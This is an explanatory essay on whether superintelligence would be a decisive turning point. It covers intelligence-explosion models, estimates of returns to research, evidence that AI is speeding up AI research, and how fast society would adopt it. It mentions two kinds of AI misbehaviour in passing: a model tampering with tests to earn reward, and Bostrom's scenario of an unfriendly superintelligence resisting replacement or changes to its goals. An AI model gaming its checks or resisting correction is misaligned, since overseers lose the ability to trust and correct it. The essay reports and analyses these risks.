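# Would Superintelligence Be a Decisive Turning Point for Humanity, and What Follows for Balancing Capability with Governance?

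## What is superintelligence, and what would make it a turning point?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including science, engineering, persuasion and business strategy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Nobody has built a superintelligence as of December 2026, though several companies are trying. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) names Meta, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

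Many philosophers, computer scientists and heads of AI companies believe that the arrival of superintelligence would be the most important event in human history. Others expect a powerful but fairly ordinary technology, more like electricity or the internet. Much of this disagreement is about facts nobody knows yet, but some of it arises because people mean different things by "turning point".

### The main terms

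Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. This is a lower bar than superintelligence but still a demanding one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they expect of human work. The best two models in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors of both, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample of intellectual work, but these results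 fall short of the "nearly all" in the definition of AGI.

The word "superintelligence" is used for systems with very different abilities. As Amadori and colleagues describe the usage, it covers both a system that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain and one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. A system of the first kind might be only slightly better than the best physicist at physics and the best lawyer at law. It would be remarkable, but much less capable than a system that could out-think eight billion people working together, so an argument that holds for the second kind may not hold for the first.

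Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system on what they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. For example, if developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be worse than any catastrophe on record, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. A permanent world dictatorship might be existential even if it killed no one.

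Expected value is used to compare choices with uncertain results. It is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one health programme will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving two million. The expected values are 1,000 lives and 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 lives, so anyone who goes strictly by expected value picks the second programme, although 999 times out of 1,000 it saves nobody. Arguments about superintelligence often similarly rely on enormous stakes to make up for a modest or unknown probability, which makes many people suspicious of them.

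Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Its defenders argue that if humanity lasts for even a small part of the time that Earth stays habitable, nearly all the people who will ever exist are yet to be born, so a choice that affects all of them matters more than almost any other. Longtermists often also believe that superintelligence would be decisive, but neither view requires the other. Someone who cares only about people now alive still has strong reason to care whether superintelligence kills them or cures their diseases.

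### Where the claim comes from

Discussions of superintelligence usually start with an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

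People often end the quotation there, but Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition already raises the alignment problem, though Good was hopeful about such a machine and even held that human survival depended on building one early. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that can improve on its own design might manage only small improvements, each harder to find than the one before.

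Nearly three decades later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge put a date on the idea and took a much darker view of it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after," he continued, "the human era will be ended." The thirty years ran out in 2023, so the forecast was at best early, but the reasoning does not depend on the date. Vinge compared the size of the change to the rise of human life on Earth, and he used an analogy with evolution to explain its speed. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and solve problems far sooner. A greater intelligence might outpace people as people outpace natural selection.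 Vinge also thought that competition made the event impossible to prevent, but that people would start it and could choose some of the conditions in which it began.

Most later writers respond to the version of the argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Announcing the book, the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted Bostrom's judgement that understanding and responding to superintelligence is quite possibly the most important challenge humanity has ever faced and, whether people succeed or fail, "probably the last challenge we will ever face". Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas and many other species now depends more on human decisions than on anything the animals do, and argues that human fate could depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Unlike gorillas, people have the advantage of moving first, because they would build the superintelligence.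 But Bostrom writes in the preface that they would get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

Good, Vinge and Bostrom make rather different claims. Good's is mainly that humans would no longer drive invention and that progress would speed up, while Bostrom's depends much more on the idea that a mistake would be final. Bostrom also hedges more than popular retellings do. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom described the success of AI research in its original ambition as "arguably" the most important event in human history, which leaves open both whether the research will succeed and when. A person could accept that and still doubt that people alive today live at what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "hinge of history".

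### Four tests of a turning point

The phrase "decisive turning point" covers four separate questions. How large is the change, meaning how much of life does it alter, and for how many people? How fast does it come, compared with the time that governments, firms and families need to respond? Can later generations undo it? Can anyone steer it, so that people's actions make a real difference to the outcome? Changes often rate high on some of these measures and low on others, as some older events show.

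The Industrial Revolution passes the test of size better than anything since the invention of farming. Average income per person across the world has risen more than tenfold since 1820, after barely moving for thousands of years. But the change was slow. Britain took most of a century to industrialise and most of the world took longer, so the disruption could last for generations. Nobody has reversed it, and doing so now would starve billions of people. Nobody steered it as a whole either, but its slowness gave people time to correct parts of it. The British Parliament began seriously restricting child labour in textile mills in 1833, decades after the mills appeared, and the law still came early enough to make a difference.

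The atomic bomb arrived strikingly fast. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945. The size of the change it brought is harder to judge. The bomb transformed war between great powers, but it left farming, medicine and most people's working lives much as they were, and a general nuclear war, which would have made the change far greater, has not happened. The record on permanence is mixed. No one can unlearn how to make a bomb, but governments have cut the world's stock from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and South Africa dismantled its entire arsenal. The bomb has also proved fairly steerable. Only nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades, in part because the weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and hide.

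The asteroid that struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago had enormous, sudden and final effects. About three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Only steering was missing, because no creature alive at the time could see the asteroid coming or do anything about it. People might now be able to deflect one. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. A similar nudge could save a city or a continent if it came years before impact, but would be useless in the last week. Steering therefore depends on when people act as well as on what they know. Bostrom's "one chance" implies the same for superintelligence, so people must do any steering beforehand.

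The same four tests make it easier to see where present-day experts part company. Amadori and colleagues sort them into three camps, which they call doctrines. (Miotti, one of the four authors, runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so people in the "replacement" camp might have drawn the lines differently.)

| Doctrine | Size | Speed | Permanence | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
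| Dominance | The first builder gains overwhelming military and economic power | Fast; some forecasts put superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029 | The leader may hold its position indefinitely | Yes, by whoever controls the first system |
| Extinction | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | About as fast | Total | Not once people have lost control |
| Replacement | AI takes over some or most human tasks, but civilisation keeps its basic shape | Slower | No final break | People keep a role, at least as owners and consumers |

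The dominance and extinction camps both expect AI to take over AI research and progress to accelerate when it does, and both think the outcome could be permanent. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether the people who build a superintelligence will be able to keep it under control. Good news about alignment should make someone in the extinction camp less afraid of the superintelligence, and possibly more afraid of its owner. It would do little to persuade someone in the replacement camp, who doubts the size and speed of the change and would first want to see AI changing the world much faster than it has so far.

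### What AI can do as of December 2026

AI still falls well short of superintelligence, but it is improving quickly at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and architectural plans. Half of the projects had taken a professional 11.5 hours or more. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By the middle of 2026 the top score was 15.8%, with some help from better software around the models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls its gain on the index large and important.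 Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the model also scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real open-source project to adopt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting the whole argument so that a computer can check every step, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Because its abilities remain uneven, the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz cites, calls it "jagged AGI". Even a far higher score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could hold down a job, because, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained, and a good deal of professional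 work is neither.

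## Could AI that improves AI advance very fast?

Whether Good's intelligence explosion would happen depends on two opposing effects. A better AI gets more research done, but each improvement takes more research than the last because the easy discoveries are made first. Progress speeds up if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster, even though the AI is still getting better.

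### The feedback loop, step by step

Suppose a company's AI systems do all of its AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and they find a way to get the same abilities from half the computing power. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips and do twice as much research each month. These researchers then try to double the software's efficiency again.

How long the next doubling of software efficiency takes depends on the returns to research, usually written r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With r = 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. With r = 0.5, the total effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

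For efficiency to double, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI workforce works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so the doublings speed up, whereas they slow down when r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the first five take 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 and 3.8 months, or about 24 months in total. With r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so they take 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 and 19.7 months, or about 59 in total. The software ends up 32 times as efficient in both cases, but progress is still accelerating in the first and slowing in the second.

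| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 49 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 59 months |
| 1 | the same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 24 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 14 months |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as the software nears its limits, and although the model can describe the start of an explosion, it can't be used to predict where the explosion would end.

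### Estimates of r

No company yet has AI doing all of its research, so researchers have to infer r for such a company from the past. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues from past software progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They guessed that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. In the simple model, five doublings take 14 months at the top of the range for r and half a century at the bottom.

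In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method. Assuming steady growth in both, they divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort to get r. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled too, so r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, which is on the border between progress speeding up and slowing down.

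Whether r comes out above or below 1 depends on which estimate of software progress is used. Cunningham and colleagues list several yearly estimates, including a 2.5-fold gain for the largest training runs and a tenfold gain for all methods together. If research effort triples in both cases, r is 0.8 for the first and 2.1 for the second. The tenfold figure comes from Anson Ho, who points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that some earlier studies of the explosion used figures that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But Ho also gives a reason to think it less likely. Much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that help mainly in very large training runs, and a company cannot make its training runs larger without more computing power.

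The loop is also weaker today than in the simple model, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues account for this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r = 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort to keep up the pace, an increase of about 15% per point. The actual increase seems smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had quadrupled their output while the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this too high, and conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration without more people or chips, although it seems to be getting stronger. But their conclusion depends heavily on r. If r = 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point,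 and the loop might already be strong enough.

### Would scarce computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models, and that takes chips. If AI produces a thousand times as many ideas while the chips stay the same, most of the ideas will wait in a queue. Economists often describe this with a formula for the pace of progress, P, that combines research labour, L, with computing power, K:

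P = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other, and when it is below zero, progress needs both. If ρ = −0.2 and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term L^ρ shrinks to zero and P approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this argument and rounds the limit to about 30. Such a limit would end an explosion, but at 30 times the normal pace, a decade of software progress would take four months. If ρ = −1, the limit is only 2, which would hardly be an explosion.

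Much therefore depends on ρ, and the data do not settle its value. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures on labour and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two models to them. Labour and computing power can easily replace each other in the first model, but not in the second, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), call for direct tests, in which a company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the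 chips, or both.

Assuming a fixed stock of chips is also deliberately harsh, since companies keep buying more. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), base their case on the combined growth of all inputs. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total, as chips multiply and software improves. Once the AI total rivals the human one, overall research effort would grow far faster than it ever has, even if r were somewhat below 1. This argument avoids the dispute over r, but unlike the pure software loop, it depends on the supply of chips and electricity continuing to grow.

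### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

Philosophers were arguing about AI that improves AI long before anyone had data on it. The best-known philosophical defence of the idea is David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers argues that there will be AI as intelligent as people, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a war or a decision to stop. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

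The last step relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI designs a successor 10% better than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as good as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no successor is ever more than about 21% better than the original. The thesis plays the same role in Chalmers's argument as the condition r ≥ 1 does in the model.

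Chalmers says little in defence of the proportionality thesis. His main evidence is that Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, helped to bring about the computer, while the average person did not. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. These replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support of its own.

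Thorstad also gives general reasons to doubt that AI could improve explosively, beginning with the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Bostrom's evidence included the claim that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short guide to Thorstad's paper, that this effort actually rose enormously.

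That rise is also Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are ever harder to catch, and points out that sending better fishermen does not put the easy fish back. But over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort doubled only about four times. By the growth-rate method that Cunningham and colleagues use for software, r for chips was therefore about 5, far above the level an explosion needs. Chip research lacked the rest of the loop, because faster chips did not do the research themselves. This example doesn't tell us r for AI software, but it does show that ideas can get much harder to find without r falling below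 1, which is what would stop the loop.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Thorstad points out that if AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but could not speed up the last tenth, the whole process would go only ten times faster. The dispute over computing power is about the same problem, which matters for modest forecasts as well as wild ones. If AI could speed up only half of the work, the whole process would never go more than twice as fast.

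The physical limits Thorstad describes are mostly limits on hardware. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions. But a loop in which AI improves AI software runs on existing chips, so these limits restrict how far it can go more than whether it can start.

The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This is a good reason to distrust phrases like "a thousand times smarter". It is a weaker argument against the loop, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings,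 for example, are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in odds. The loop depends on AI getting more research done, regardless of how that affects a score for intelligence.

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini has answered these objections in two papers. *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend but almost as worrying for safety. It also defends the strong version, using evidence of rapid growth in machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but holds that AI could still improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

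Thorstad's paper leaves room for that middle position. It argues against the prediction of a long period of accelerating growth that carries AI several orders of magnitude past human intelligence, but it grants that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes just "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The burden of proof, the physical limits and the doubts about measuring intelligence are strongest against extreme versions, such as Bostrom's takeoff within days, and do little to undermine the possibility of three years of AI progress in one. To rule that out, a sceptic would need to show that r is well below 1 or that a bottleneck takes hold early, and the evidence on both points is still unclear.

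### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish evidence about their own research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this overstates the gain, since more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by four, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on polls.

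Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks. In one test, the model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview a 52-fold one in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued the wrong approach and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The improvement is real, but the 64% overstates how often models choose better than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had chosen poorly.

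The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does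 not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes overall AI progress about 1.7 times as fast, and they have moved their forecasts earlier as a result. The effect on research itself must be larger because, as Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, progress also comes from adding chips, which AI researchers do not directly supply. Suppose that computing power for training grows about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, as in the past. For AI to raise the overall pace 1.7 times through software alone, software would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before.

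Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), believes that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this review.

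These findings make it hard to argue that AI does little for AI research, but outsiders cannot fully check them. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A doubled pace is also not yet an explosion, which in the feedback model requires progress to keep speeding up while the number of people and chips stays fixed. At the leading companies, neither is fixed. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because it cannot exceed 100%.

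The current acceleration could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress will look very fast while AI reduces the computing power needed for that step towards zero, but training will always need at least half the original amount. The spurt continues only if AI learns to improve the other step as well. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the ones AI can most easily practise and check, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in software and mathematics and slow progress in fields where results are harder to check.

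## Would fast progress in AI change society just as fast?

An AI company can copy a better model onto all of its chips within hours, but hospitals, courts and power grids take years to change. How quickly superintelligence changes ordinary life would therefore depend on how fast it leads to new technology and how fast people put that technology to use.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do research as well as people can, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis,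 which really took thirteen days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

The danger of fast progress comes from people still thinking at their current speed. If their thinking sped up too, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis and believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

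MacAskill and Moorhouse base their expectation of such a pace on the economics of research. Adding researchers brings diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries run out and people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, they estimate that research effort growing by 4% a year has improved technology by about 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, reaching about 620 times its original size after ten years (21.5 × 1.4^10). In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and there is no software explosion, but AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total. That is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

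This calculation treats thinking as the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that laboratories and slow experiments matter too, and to allow for these they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a thousandfold margin. But nearly all of that margin disappears with a fairly reasonable change to one equation, which they consider in a footnote. In this version, extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments to finish. Technology then improves by about 20% a year in the conservative scenario, only about a third faster than the rate needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, even before accounting for easy discoveries running out. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case then "no longer seems clear".

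They also point out that the pace of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. That is correct, but it means their forecast could come true without most people's lives changing nearly as much as they did in the twentieth century.

### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and stay in control of it, as they did with electricity and the internet. They count both of those as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

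*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages between a new method and its effects on society. The table is based on Narayanan's slides on the paper for the World Bank.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Application | Companies turn methods into products, such as AI code editors | Products have to be reliable as well as capable | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
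| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Firms have to reorganise, and governments have to change laws | Economic statistics |

Self-driving cars show how slow the second stage can be. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because they practice on public roads, where mistakes can kill. AI tools can also disappoint once people use them. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

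Narayanan's example of diffusion is the electric motor. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of research by the economic historian Paul David, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Electrification took about forty years to get halfway. Steam-powered factories were laid out around one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and owners gained little by replacing that engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

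The sharpest reply to the essay came from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to approve, buy and install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures depend heavily on what a survey counts as use. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for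 at most 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies more convincingly that the only users who matter for its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and already use their newest models for research. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms therefore does little to ease worries about a sudden shift in power. It matters much more for forecasts of rapid cures and general prosperity, which depend on those institutions.

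Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on how much AI could change society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI changes society. They reject both the assumption that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing institutions are fixed and technology must fit around them. In medicine, people who make the first assumption expect AI to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Others reply that clinical trials take years, and usually stop there. Kapoor and colleagues think the next step is to ask whether people can make drug testing faster. Their forecast therefore depends partly on people's choices, because AI would change society sooner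 than they predict if governments took their advice and reformed the slowest institutions.

### Which bottlenecks could AI remove?

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in AI research applies to any step-by-step process. If AI makes a share p of the work instant, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − p) times as fast, however clever the AI is. The process is ten times as fast if p is 90% and a hundred times as fast if p is 99%.

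Fitting a century of progress into a decade means going ten times as fast. If all research were to speed up that much, AI would have to remove nine-tenths of the time a typical project takes. It could not do that for a drug that took ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials, because making everything else instant would speed up development by a factor of only 10/6, or about 1.7.

But more projects can finish each year even if each one takes just as long. If companies began a hundred times as many six-year trials, the first results would still take six years, but after that a hundred times as many would arrive every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore say that fixed delays would postpone the century of progress without cancelling it. Their point holds for projects that can run side by side, as long as there are enough patients and clinics. It fails where each project needs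 the results of the last, because the delays then add up.

AI could probably shorten some of the experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could reanalyse old data, replace some tests with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments. Simulations are limited by what people already know about the thing being simulated, so they should help much more with a well-understood material than with a new drug's rare side effects.

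Learning from experience may be easier to speed up than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive does not have to take the two decades that self-driving cars needed. Today's AI needs far more examples than people do. If future AI needed as few as a teenager does, it could learn many jobs after a short time in the workplace, and one of the main reasons for slow progress would largely disappear.

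Robots could provide the physical labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a $100,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $50,000 a year and worked five times as many hours would do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, so companies would build robots as fast as they could. Nobody sells such a robot yet, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

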